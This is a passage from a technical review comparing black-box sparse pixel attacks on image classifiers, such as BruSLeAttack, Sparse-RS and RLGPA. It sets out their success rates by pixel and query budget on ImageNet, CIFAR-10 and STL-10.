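The fixed colours don't explain BruSLeAttack's advantage. They made almost no difference to Sparse-RS at 200 pixels, and Vo and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet with 1.0% of the pixels, or about 500. After 4,000 queries, Sparse-RS had a targeted success rate on ResNet-50 of 67.3% with fixed colours and 69.3% without them, while BruSLeAttack reached 88.6%. After 10,000 queries, the rates were 93.8%, 94.3% and 97.7%, respectively.

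The remaining possible causes of the 21-point gap between BruSLeAttack and the restricted Sparse-RS at 4,000 queries are the weights, the map of colour differences and the rate at which each attack reduces the size of its swaps. The map had little effect at 300 pixels, and the swap sizes are probably similar. With an exponent of −0.24, BruSLeAttack would replace about 1.2% of its pixels at query 1,000 of a targeted attack, compared with 1.25% for Sparse-RS in a run planned for 10,000 queries.

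The weights are therefore the most likely explanation, but the paper doesn't test this directly by running BruSLeAttack with every weight held equal. Fixed colours may also help indirectly, because the record of a pixel is easier to interpret when the pixel always has the same colour.

An attack that learns from past queries can still be inefficient. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues uses an evolutionary algorithm, which combines the better candidates from each round to produce the next. In an untargeted test on CIFAR-10 with five pixels and 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 62.3% of images, compared with 86.4% for BruSLeAttack.

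### Searching with labels alone

In the worked example, a label-only attacker would have received the true class for queries 1, 2 and 3. The margins were 1.4, 1.7 and 0.6, but the attacker could not have told the good swap from the bad one using the labels. A label shows only which side of the decision boundary an image is on, and changing a few random pixels almost always leaves the image on the same side.

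Label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting from an image that the network already assigns to a different class from the original. In a targeted attack, this is usually a photograph that the network assigns to the target class. The attack copies pixels from the original image into this photograph and checks the label after each step. It keeps the copied pixels if the label is still the target class and undoes the step otherwise. Every query is now useful, because it shows whether the attack still works with those pixels restored.

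The drawback is that nearly every pixel differs from the original at the start, so on ImageNet the attack has to restore almost 50,000 pixels to get down to 250 changed ones.

Pointwise, an attack from 2019, greedily goes through the changes to an image and undoes those it doesn't need. At one pixel per query, 10,000 queries would restore at most a fifth of the image. *RLGPA* reran Pointwise on ImageNet and found a similar pace, with about 75% of the image still changed after 10,000 queries and 66% after 20,000 in the median targeted attack.

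SparseEvo, which Vo and colleagues introduced in 2022, can restore many pixels with one query. It uses masks with one entry per pixel, where a 1 keeps the pixel from the starting photograph and a 0 restores the original pixel. An evolutionary algorithm combines masks, turns ones into zeros and favours the masks that preserve the wrong label with the fewest ones.

At its standard setting, RLGPA restores changed colour values in groups that each contain 0.2% of the remaining changes, so the first query of a targeted attack restores about 300 of the 150,528 values. The attack regroups the remaining changes after at most 32 queries. If every restoration succeeded, only 0.5% of the values would still be changed after about 2,600 queries. Real attacks need many more queries because restorations fail more often as the image approaches the decision boundary.

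Before each batch, a small neural network chooses the group size and one of three ways to form and order the groups. The attack can start with the smallest colour changes, with the groups that have the largest average change, or with the values it has failed to restore the fewest times. Reinforcement learning trains the network to make these choices, with a reward for each successful reduction.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that regrouping matters more than this learning. The median targeted attack ended with 24.5 changed colour values, compared with 128 when the groups were fixed from the start. When the attack always used its record of failed restorations, at a fixed group size, the median was 25.5, which was not significantly different from 24.5 (p = 0.85).

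The learning also depends on attacking many images in a row. When the network started from scratch on each image, the median rose to 122.5. An attacker with only one image would therefore do better with the fixed rule.

### Results of label-only attacks on ImageNet

The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 from *RLGPA*, with 5,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Each rate is based on 200 images.

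| Task | Largest share changed | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.1% | not reported | 21.5% | 89.0% |
| Untargeted | 0.5% | not reported | 72.0% | 99.5% |
| Untargeted | 1.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Targeted | 0.1% | not reported | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Targeted | 0.5% | not reported | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| Targeted | 1.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The figures for Pointwise and SparseEvo come from a paper that presents a rival attack, and they may have been tuned less carefully than the paper's own attack. The units also favour RLGPA, because its limit is measured in colour values instead of pixels. A limit of 0.1% lets RLGPA change 150 colour values, in up to 150 different pixels. SparseEvo keeps or restores whole pixels, so the same limit lets it change only 50 pixels.

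SparseEvo was ahead in one of the ImageNet settings. On a vision transformer, with 2,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, its untargeted success rate was 74.0%, compared with 51.5% for RLGPA. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA led by 98.0% to 93.0%.

Targeted attacks benefit greatly from scores. Vo and colleagues found that BruSLeAttack had a much higher success rate on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries than SparseEvo and Pointwise had with 20,000. RLGPA narrows the gap but still succeeds less often than BruSLeAttack. With 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.5% of the pixels, RLGPA reached the target class on 27.0% of images, while BruSLeAttack reached it in 82.7% of attempts with 0.4% of the pixels. The two papers used different images and target classes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

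The advantage is much smaller for untargeted attacks. RLGPA's 89.0% success rate with 150 colour values is close to BruSLeAttack's 90.8% with 40 pixels and the same 5,000 queries, although RLGPA's changes may be spread over more pixels. An untargeted attack can aim for any wrong label, so it can start from an image much closer to the original than a photograph of another object. Pointwise's results suggest that the experiment did this, since its median untargeted attack still differed from the original in only 0.24% of the image after 2,000 queries.

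A label-only attack doesn't necessarily become competitive when it can use scores. When Vo and colleagues made SparseEvo minimise a score-based loss on CIFAR-10, it always changed at least 50% of the pixels, because the loss can fall without the attack changing fewer pixels. A more thorough adaptation with fixed random colours succeeded in 78.6% of targeted attacks with 40 pixels and 500 queries, compared with 98.5% for BruSLeAttack.

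Adapting a dense attack to change few pixels is no easier. Vo and colleagues modified HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that normally makes small changes to the whole image, to limit the number of pixels it changes. On CIFAR-10, the modified version still changed more than 93% of pixels on average, even after 20,000 queries.

### Other ways to choose pixels

An attacker who has a network similar to the target can use it to decide which pixels to try first. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the pixels by the gradient of this substitute network, then works down the ranking on the real target. At each pixel, it tests all eight ways to raise or lower the three colour values by a fixed amount and keeps the best result. Unlike CornerSearch, which tests each pixel on the unaltered image, GreedyPixel tests each one with all the earlier changes in place.

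A full pass takes eight queries per pixel, as many as CornerSearch's initial scan. With 10,000 queries, the attack reaches only the first 1,250 pixels, about 2.5% of the image, so its success depends heavily on the ranking. Wang and colleagues found that substitutes trained to resist attacks ranked pixels better than ordinary networks did.

GreedyPixel is designed mainly for attacks that limit how much each colour value may change, not how many pixels may change, so its success rates under such a limit are not comparable with those of Sparse-RS or BruSLeAttack. If limited to 50 pixels, it would need only 400 queries to go through its 50 top-ranked pixels once, but if the ranking had left out the useful pixels, further passes would not add them. Unlike Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack, it also needs a suitable substitute network.

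Several other methods change what the attack searches over. Song and Jung mention a 2023 attack that rearranges a few of the image's pixels, and an earlier one that uses evolutionary search to place lines and curves. They also describe a 2024 attack on classifiers and object detectors that uses reinforcement learning to decide which changes to remember and which to forget. A 2026 extension of the 2024 attack uses only labels, but it targets segmentation models, so its results are limited evidence of success rates on ImageNet classifiers.

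## Success rates on ImageNet by pixel budget and query budget

On ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, Sparse-RS can nearly always cause a misclassification by changing 50 pixels, but forcing a chosen label takes more pixels and far more queries. Croce and colleagues measured Sparse-RS at two pixel budgets with high query limits. Vo and colleagues later compared Sparse-RS with BruSLeAttack at a range of lower query limits.

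### Untargeted attacks with 50 or 150 pixels

Croce and colleagues attacked VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries per image. The success rates cover only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 379 for VGG-16-BN and 389 for ResNet-50.

| Attack | VGG, k = 50 | VGG, k = 150 | ResNet-50, k = 50 | ResNet-50, k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 97.6% | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |
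| PGD0 with estimated gradients | 49.1% | 68.1% | 38.0% | 59.4% |
| JSMA-CE with estimated gradients | 33.5% | 58.8% | 29.0% | 49.4% |
| ADMM | 8.3% | 16.9% | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Sparse-RS does better with 50 pixels than any of the older methods does with 150. PGD0 and JSMA-CE estimate the gradient from at most 5,000 random directions, while the image has 150,528 colour values, so their estimates are only a rough guide to which pixels matter. Croce and colleagues tested more directions per step for PGD0, which used more queries but left the success rate about the same. The ADMM attack has a different goal, since it first finds any successful change and then tries to reduce the number of pixels changed.

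Beating these competing attacks isn't a very demanding test, because Croce and colleagues made the score-based versions of PGD0 and JSMA-CE themselves, and the paper that introduced the ADMM attack gives sparse results only for MNIST. BruSLeAttack is a better comparison because its designers built it for this task.

### Untargeted attacks with 20 to 100 pixels

Vo and colleagues ran Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack on 500 correctly classified images, each from a different class, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each table cell gives the percentage success rates on ResNet-50, first for Sparse-RS and then for BruSLeAttack.

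| Pixels | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 52.4 / 58.8 | 58.4 / 65.0 | 61.8 / 68.4 | 65.4 / 70.4 | 66.4 / 72.4 |
| 40 (0.08%) | 72.8 / 77.4 | 81.2 / 86.8 | 84.6 / 89.0 | 85.6 / 90.4 | 86.8 / 90.8 |
| 80 (0.16%) | 87.0 / 89.4 | 90.8 / 95.2 | 93.4 / 96.8 | 94.4 / 97.6 | 94.8 / 98.4 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 88.6 / 92.2 | 92.4 / 96.6 | 94.4 / 97.8 | 95.2 / 98.4 | 95.4 / 98.6 |

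Extra pixels help most when the pixel budget is small. With 5,000 queries, raising the budget from 20 to 40 pixels let BruSLeAttack fool the network on 92 more images. Going from 40 to 80 pixels added another 38, and going from 80 to 100 added only one.

Extra queries also help less and less. With 100 pixels, the attack succeeded on 22 more images in the second thousand queries and one more in the fifth thousand. With 20 pixels, it still succeeded on ten more images in the fifth thousand, but failed on 138.

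Some of those 138 probably have a successful 20-pixel change that the search didn't find. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested several 20-pixel attacks, including some that use gradients, on a standard ResNet-50, and only 15.0% of all images were still classified correctly under every attack. Clean accuracy is about 76%, so a successful 20-pixel change exists for at least 80% of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

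### Targeted attacks

Croce and colleagues assigned each of 500 images a random target class and allowed attacks to change up to 150 pixels and make up to 100,000 queries. Sparse-RS reached the target class on 98.2% of images with VGG and 95.6% with ResNet-50. PGD0 with estimated gradients reached it on 0.4% and 1.4%, and JSMA-CE never did. On ResNet-50, the median targeted attack took 6,960 queries, about 140 times the median of 49 for untargeted attacks.

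Vo and colleagues attacked 200 images towards five random classes each, for 1,000 attacks per network. They argue that using one target per image, as Croce and colleagues did, could bias the results because an easy class might come up several times. Classes do repeat, since 500 random draws from about 1,000 classes give only about 390 different ones. But hard classes repeat as often as easy ones, so repeats make the measured rate noisier without biasing it.

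The table gives targeted success rates on ResNet-50 in per cent, again with Sparse-RS first and BruSLeAttack second.

| Pixels | 4,000 queries | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.2%) | 20.6 / 23.6 | 29.6 / 31.6 | 33.4 / 36.6 | 38.4 / 40.4 |
| 200 (0.4%) | 49.9 / 57.3 | 65.5 / 69.4 | 74.1 / 77.3 | 79.1 / 82.7 |
| 300 (0.6%) | 59.6 / 75.1 | 74.0 / 86.3 | 85.0 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 93.0 |
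| 400 (0.8%) | 65.8 / 84.3 | 79.2 / 90.6 | 87.9 / 94.3 | 93.4 / 96.4 |
| 500 (1.0%) | 69.3 / 88.6 | 82.1 / 94.2 | 89.8 / 96.8 | 94.3 / 97.7 |

The row for 100 pixels comes from a smaller experiment with 500 pairs of an image and a target class. That experiment also covered 200 pixels, and its results there at 10,000 queries were within 0.3 points of those in the table, so the rows should be comparable.

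With a budget of 100 pixels, BruSLeAttack caused a misclassification on 98.6% of images within 5,000 queries. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, succeeded in only 40.4% of attempts within 10,000 queries. Raising the budget to 200 pixels roughly doubled the targeted success rate. Going to 300 pixels added 10.3 percentage points, going to 400 added 3.4, and going to 500 added 1.3.

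The benefit of extra queries depends on the pixel budget. Between 8,000 and 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack's success rate rose by 0.9 percentage points with 500 pixels and by 5.4 points with 200, so at 200 pixels it would probably have kept rising with a larger query budget.

### Trading pixels for queries

An attacker with few queries can often compensate by changing more pixels. In the untargeted experiment on ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack had a higher success rate with 40 pixels and 1,000 queries (77.4%) than with 20 pixels and 5,000 queries (72.4%). In the targeted experiment, its success rate was about the same with 400 pixels and 4,000 queries (84.3%) as with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries (82.7%).

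To fool the network on 90% of images in the untargeted experiment, BruSLeAttack needed at most:

- 1,000 queries with 100 pixels;
- 2,000 queries with 80 pixels;
- 4,000 queries with 40 pixels.

With 20 pixels, the attack didn't reach a 90% success rate within 5,000 queries. In the targeted experiment, it passed 90% by 6,000 queries with 400 or 500 pixels and by 8,000 queries with 300 pixels. With 200 pixels, it didn't pass 90% within 10,000 queries.

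The next table shows what happened on ResNet-50 when the attacker doubled one budget and kept the other the same.

| Attack | Starting budgets | Success rate | With twice the queries | With twice the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLeAttack, untargeted | 20 pixels, 1,000 queries | 58.8% | 65.0% | 77.4% |
| BruSLeAttack, untargeted | 40 pixels, 2,000 queries | 86.8% | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| BruSLeAttack, targeted | 200 pixels, 4,000 queries | 57.3% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
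| Sparse-RS, untargeted | 20 pixels, 1,000 queries | 52.4% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Sparse-RS, targeted | 200 pixels, 4,000 queries | 49.9% | 74.1% | 65.8% |

Doubling the pixels raised the success rate more than doubling the queries in every case except targeted Sparse-RS. That attack succeeded 65.8% of the time with 400 pixels and 4,000 queries, compared with 79.1% with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries. Doubling the queries also worked better for targeted Sparse-RS on the other two networks that Vo and colleagues tested, though by only 1.4 points on the vision transformer.

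The size of the swaps may explain this, because large swaps are more likely to remove useful pixels. In a single run of 10,000 queries with the published settings, Sparse-RS would still have been swapping four pixels at a time shortly before query 4,000 with a 400-pixel budget, and two at a time with a 200-pixel budget. By query 10,000 the swaps had become smaller and the extra pixels did help, with success rates of 93.4% at 400 pixels and 79.1% at 200.

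### BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS

BruSLeAttack had the higher success rate in all 60 untargeted combinations of network, pixel budget and query budget, and in all 48 targeted ones in the main experiment. These 108 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same images and an image fooled by query 1,000 still counts as fooled at query 5,000.

In untargeted attacks, BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS is small, between 2.4 and 6.6 percentage points on ResNet-50. At 5,000 queries, the lead with 80 or 100 pixels is significant under McNemar's test no matter how much the two attacks' failures overlap. With 20 or 40 pixels, it is significant if at least half of the images that survived BruSLeAttack also survived Sparse-RS, which is very likely.

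On the other two networks, the untargeted lead is five images or fewer out of 500 in 15 of the 40 comparisons. A lead that small can never be significant under this test.

The lead in targeted attacks is much larger in some settings. The table gives it in percentage points for all three networks. ResNet-50 (SIN) is a ResNet-50 trained on different images, and ViT-B/16 is the vision transformer.

| Network and pixel budget | 4,000 queries | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
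|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 200 pixels | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, 500 pixels | 19.3 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 (SIN), 200 pixels | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 (SIN), 500 pixels | 23.2 | 15.8 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 200 pixels | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16, 500 pixels | 13.7 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 12.5 |

On the two ResNets, BruSLeAttack succeeds far more often than Sparse-RS with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries. By 10,000 queries, both attacks succeed more than 90% of the time, which limits the gap to less than 10 percentage points. Part of the lead at 4,000 queries may come from measuring Sparse-RS before it has finished its planned search.

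That can't explain the result on the vision transformer, where BruSLeAttack was still 12.5 points ahead of Sparse-RS with 500 pixels at the final checkpoint. Even if the 1,000 attacks counted as only 200 independent ones, the standard error of this difference would be at most about four points. This lead is the clearest evidence that BruSLeAttack searches better than Sparse-RS.

BruSLeAttack's small lead on ResNet-50 at 10,000 queries is less secure because it depends on the initial rate at which the attack replaces pixels. In the experiment with 500 pairs, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 82.4% of attacks with 200 pixels at its standard rate of 0.05, compared with 78.8% for Sparse-RS. At a rate of 0.03, its success rate fell to 80.0%, which cut the lead from 3.6 points to 1.2.

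The rate setting makes little difference where BruSLeAttack leads Sparse-RS by a wide margin. With 300 pixels and 4,000 queries, BruSLeAttack's success rate was 75.6% at one setting and 75.4% at the other, compared with 57.6% for Sparse-RS.

### Two ResNets and a vision transformer

ResNet-50 (SIN) has the same structure as the ordinary ResNet-50, but its training used Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in the style of various paintings. This training makes a network rely more on shapes and less on textures. ViT-B/16 divides the image into 16×16-pixel patches and relates them to one another through attention. The three networks have similar clean accuracies of 76.15% (ResNet-50), 76.72% (SIN) and 77.91% (ViT).

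The table shows BruSLeAttack's success rates with 5,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 10,000 for targeted ones.

| Task | Pixels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (SIN) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 20 | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.7% |
| Untargeted | 40 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 74.6% |
| Untargeted | 80 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Untargeted | 100 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Targeted | 200 | 82.7% | 70.9% | 49.0% |
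| Targeted | 300 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 67.3% |
| Targeted | 400 | 96.4% | 92.4% | 79.0% |
| Targeted | 500 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the SIN network is as vulnerable as the ordinary one. The untargeted results are consistent with this, differing by at most 3.2 points, but the targeted results are not. With 200 pixels, the targeted success rate is 11.8 points lower on the SIN network, a gap nearly three times the standard error even if the 1,000 attacks are treated as a sample of only 200. Sparse-RS shows a similar gap, succeeding in 68.5% of attacks on the SIN network and 79.1% on the ordinary one.

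The vision transformer is harder to fool than either ResNet. In untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack needed about twice as many pixels on the transformer as on the ordinary ResNet-50 to reach a similar success rate. On the transformer, BruSLeAttack succeeded 74.6% of the time with 40 pixels and 90.0% with 80. On ResNet-50, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with 20 pixels and 90.8% with 40. In targeted attacks, doubling the pixels was not quite enough to match the ResNet-50 success rate, which was 82.7% with 200 pixels, compared with 79.0% on the transformer with 400.

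The gap in percentage points narrows as the pixel budget grows, but this is partly because success rates can't exceed 100%. With 100 pixels, the attack failed on 37 of the 500 images on the transformer and only 7 on ResNet-50. In targeted attacks on the transformer with 500 pixels, the last 2,000 queries still added 5.5 points to the success rate, so a larger query budget would probably close some of the gap.

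Vo and colleagues credit attention for the transformer's robustness. They say the network is harder to mislead through a small subset of pixels because some of its early layers can take in the whole image at once. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 starts by combining only neighbouring pixels.

They support this explanation with earlier research on transformers, not with an experiment of their own. Their appendix shows a few attacked images next to maps of where each network focuses. In some, such as those of a snake and a goldfinch, the changed pixels cluster in the areas the transformer attends to. In the untargeted examples, however, the attack didn't need to change those areas. Neither a few pictures nor a comparison of three networks that differ in many other ways can show whether attention makes the network more robust.

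Other explanations are possible. For example, the transformer's first step mixes all 256 pixels of a patch, while each filter in ResNet-50's first layer covers 49, so one extreme pixel could have less influence in the transformer before attention begins. A better test would compare transformers that differ only in how far their attention reaches.

Random search may also be unusually bad at finding successful changes on transformers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the random-search attack Sparse-RS with the gradient-guided attack GRS on five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels. On the one transformer, XCiT, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of all images correctly classified and GRS left 26.4%, a difference of 13.9 points. On the four convolutional networks, the difference was only 1.8 to 2.6 points.

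If the same is true of ViT-B/16, the success rates in the table understate how vulnerable it is. But a weak search can't fully explain the XCiT result, because each of the other networks classified at most 7.7% of images correctly under GRS. XCiT is also an imperfect stand-in for ViT-B/16, since it was trained against dense attacks and its attention works across feature channels instead of image patches.

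### Agreement between studies

The studies used different images and query limits, but their results for Sparse-RS on ResNet-50 can still be used to check one another. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the network still classified 20.0%, 5.3% and 1.7% of 1,000 images correctly under Sparse-RS attacks with budgets of 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The table converts these figures to success rates using the clean accuracy of 76.15% that Vo and colleagues give for their ResNet-50. If the network's clean accuracy on these 1,000 images were three percentage points higher or lower, the success rate at 20 pixels would change by about one percentage point.

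| Pixels | Croce and colleagues, 10,000 queries | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, 10,000 queries | Vo and colleagues, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 73.7% | 66.4% |
| 50 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 86.8% with 40 pixels, 92.4% with 60 |
| 100 | – | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| 150 | 100% | – | – |

At 50 pixels, the success rates in the two studies with 10,000 queries differ by 1.6 points, about one standard error. We would expect close agreement because both studies used the margin as the loss and started by replacing the same share of pixels.

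The difference at 20 pixels is larger (7.3 points), but one query budget is also twice the other. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, Sparse-RS gained 6.0 points between 1,000 and 2,000 queries and 7.0 points between 2,000 and 4,000. If doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added a similar amount, the success rate would be 72% or 73%, very close to the converted figure.

The targeted results also agree. In Croce and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with 150 pixels was 50% after 6,960 queries. Vo and colleagues tested 100 and 200 pixels, but not 150. Interpolating between their checkpoints gives success rates of about 31% and 68% at the same query count, and the midpoint is close to 50%. The match is probably partly luck, because success doesn't rise linearly with the number of pixels and the two experiments may have used different search schedules.

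These checks cover only Sparse-RS on ResNet-50. Neither of the other two studies tested BruSLeAttack, so all the evidence here for its lead on ImageNet comes from its designers.

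## ImageNet compared with CIFAR-10 and STL-10

In published results, ImageNet classifiers may or may not be harder to fool with a sparse attack than classifiers of smaller images, depending on whether the comparison fixes the number of changed pixels, their share of the image or the number of queries. ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 also differ in much more than resolution.

### Targeted results on the smaller datasets

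Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-9 trained on STL-10. For CIFAR-10, they attacked each of 1,000 images once for each of its nine wrong classes, making 9,000 attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with Sparse-RS first and BruSLeAttack second.

| CIFAR-10 pixels | 100 queries | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1.0%) | 36.2 / 42.3 | 50.6 / 54.7 | 58.2 / 61.5 | 62.6 / 65.3 | 66.3 / 68.2 |
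| 20 (2.0%) | 60.5 / 66.0 | 76.1 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 84.8 | 86.9 / 88.3 | 89.2 / 90.2 |
| 30 (2.9%) | 71.3 / 75.5 | 85.7 / 88.2 | 91.2 / 92.9 | 94.3 / 95.2 | 95.8 / 96.6 |
| 40 (3.9%) | 75.9 / 80.4 | 90.2 / 91.2 | 94.8 / 95.4 | 97.0 / 97.4 | 98.0 / 98.5 |

For STL-10, they attacked every test image that the network classified correctly, again targeting each of the nine wrong classes. Their appendix gives the count as 6,677 of 10,000, but STL-10 has 8,000 test images, and 6,677 of 8,000 matches the network's reported accuracy of 83.5%.

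| STL-10 pixels | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.22%) | 53.8 / 57.7 | 61.7 / 65.1 | 65.8 / 68.8 | 68.0 / 71.2 |
| 30 (0.33%) | 65.6 / 70.3 | 74.0 / 77.6 | 78.0 / 81.2 | 80.7 / 83.4 |
| 40 (0.43%) | 73.3 / 78.2 | 81.5 / 85.0 | 85.2 / 88.3 | 87.5 / 90.3 |
| 50 (0.54%) | 78.7 / 83.3 | 86.3 / 89.8 | 89.6 / 92.6 | 91.6 / 94.1 |

BruSLeAttack leads in every cell of both tables. On STL-10 it leads by 2.5 to 4.9 points, far too much to be chance with so many images. On CIFAR-10 the lead falls from 6.1 points at the smallest budgets to half a point at the largest. Although that last lead is small, ten runs of BruSLeAttack with different random seeds gave between 98.2% and 98.5%, all above the single Sparse-RS result of 98.0%. The choice of attack matters more on ImageNet, where BruSLeAttack's lead in targeted attacks reached 19 points on the same type of network.

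### Four comparisons, two answers

The next table compares BruSLeAttack's success rates across the datasets. The ImageNet figures are for the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Basis of comparison | Smaller images | Larger images | Easier to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, targeted | CIFAR-10, 500 queries: 90.2% | STL-10, 4,000 queries: 71.2% | CIFAR-10 |
| About 0.4% of pixels, 4,000 queries, targeted | STL-10: 90.3% | ImageNet: 57.3% | STL-10 |
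| 1.0% of pixels, different query limits, targeted | CIFAR-10, 500 queries: 68.2% | ImageNet, 10,000 queries: 97.7% | ImageNet |
| About 0.1% of pixels, 1,000 queries, untargeted | CIFAR-10: 27.9% | ImageNet: 77.4% | ImageNet |

When attacks change the same number of pixels, smaller images are easier to attack. The STL-10 attack had eight times as many queries as the CIFAR-10 attack and still did worse, so the difference in query limits can't explain the result. The ImageNet experiments have no targeted results below 100 pixels, but they fit this pattern. With 4,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 23.6% of attempts on ImageNet with 100 pixels and in 94.1% on STL-10 with only 50.

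At the same share of pixels per image, the attack can change about five times as many pixels on ImageNet as on STL-10, yet its targeted success rate at 4,000 queries is 33 points lower on ImageNet. The shares differ slightly because the experiment used 200 pixels on ImageNet, whereas 40 pixels on STL-10 correspond to 218. Interpolating between the ImageNet results for 200 and 300 pixels suggests that the extra 18 would add about three points. When the attack can change only 0.2% of the pixels, the gap is larger, with success rates of 71.2% on STL-10 and 23.6% on ImageNet.

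In the third comparison, the ImageNet attack had 10,000 queries, 20 times as many as the CIFAR-10 attack, which may explain why the order seems to reverse. On CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels, doubling the queries from 200 to 400 added 10.6 points. Going from 500 to 10,000 would take more than four doublings, so a longer CIFAR-10 attack might close much of the 29.5-point gap. It might also stall, because some images may have no successful change of only 10 pixels. We can't tell which would happen because the CIFAR-10 runs stopped at 500 queries.

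The untargeted comparison uses the same query limit on both datasets and still favours ImageNet. Vo and colleagues tested very small budgets on CIFAR-10 to compare BruSLeAttack with the one-pixel attack.

| Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Pixels | Share of image | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.10% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.29% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.49% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 58.8% |
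| ImageNet | 40 | 0.08% | 77.4% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.20% | 92.2% |

The one-pixel attack succeeded on 19.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with one pixel and 41.9% with three. Changing 0.20% of the pixels on ImageNet succeeded more often than changing 0.49% on CIFAR-10. By pixel count, though, CIFAR-10 is easier to attack, since changing five pixels there succeeded more often than changing 40 on ImageNet.

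### Scaling the queries with the image

If the attacker may change a fixed share of the pixels and every changed pixel must be useful, the linear model discussed earlier predicts that the number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of pixels in the image. This suggests also comparing the datasets at query limits proportional to their pixel counts. A limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet corresponds to about 1,840 on STL-10 and 200 on CIFAR-10. The STL-10 figures below are interpolated between the published checkpoints.

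| Share of pixels | Smaller dataset | ImageNet, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.2% | STL-10: 64% | 40.4% |
| About 0.4% | STL-10: 84% | 82.7% |
| 0.54% and 0.60% | STL-10: 89% | 93.0% |
| 1.0% | CIFAR-10: 54.7% | 97.7% |

With both budgets scaled, the 33-point gap at 0.4% almost disappears. ImageNet is still harder to attack than CIFAR-10 at 0.2% but much easier at 1.0%, so the order depends on the share of pixels the attacker may change.

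It is also possible to fix the success rate and ask what each dataset requires. BruSLeAttack reached about 90% in targeted attacks with:

- 20 pixels (2.0%) and 500 queries on CIFAR-10;
- 40 pixels (0.43%) and 4,000 queries on STL-10;
- 300 pixels (0.60%) and 8,000 queries on ImageNet.

The number of changed pixels rises from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 to ImageNet, although the query limit rises too. The share of the image changed falls sharply from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and then rises slightly for ImageNet. With only 4,000 queries on ImageNet, changing 500 pixels (1.0% of the image) gave a success rate of 88.6%, so matching the STL-10 success rate at that query limit would take more than 500 pixels.

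### Ten classes and a thousand

ImageNet's larger number of classes makes untargeted attacks easier and targeted attacks harder. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, many close to the right one, such as another breed of dog. A targeted attack must produce one particular label out of those 999, compared with one out of nine on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, and a randomly chosen ImageNet target is usually an unrelated object.

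The results fit this explanation. With 100 pixels and 4,000 queries on ImageNet, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 98.4% of untargeted attacks and 23.6% of targeted ones. With 500 queries on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in about 94% of untargeted attacks using eight pixels and 68.2% of targeted attacks using ten. Requiring a particular label lowered the success rate by roughly 75 percentage points on ImageNet and 26 on CIFAR-10.

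ImageNet's thousand classes probably make it look harder to attack than STL-10 in the targeted comparison and easier to attack than CIFAR-10 in the untargeted one. Both comparisons, made at equal shares of pixels and equal numbers of queries, are therefore suspect. Neither measures how vulnerable an ImageNet-sized image would be in a ten-class task.

### Networks, training data and attack settings

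Each dataset also has its own network. ResNet-18 correctly classifies 95.28% of CIFAR-10 test images, ResNet-9 83.5% of STL-10 images, and ResNet-50 76.15% of ImageNet images. Attacking only correctly classified images removes the initial errors from the success rate, but the remaining images still differ in margin. A less accurate network probably classifies more images correctly by a narrow margin, and these are easy to attack.

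On ImageNet, success rates can vary widely between networks at the same resolution. With 200 pixels and 4,000 queries, BruSLeAttack's targeted success rate was 57.3% on ResNet-50 and 26.0% on the vision transformer. This 31-point difference is almost as large as the 33-point gap between STL-10 and ImageNet. Training matters as well, since the rate was 47.8% on the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet.

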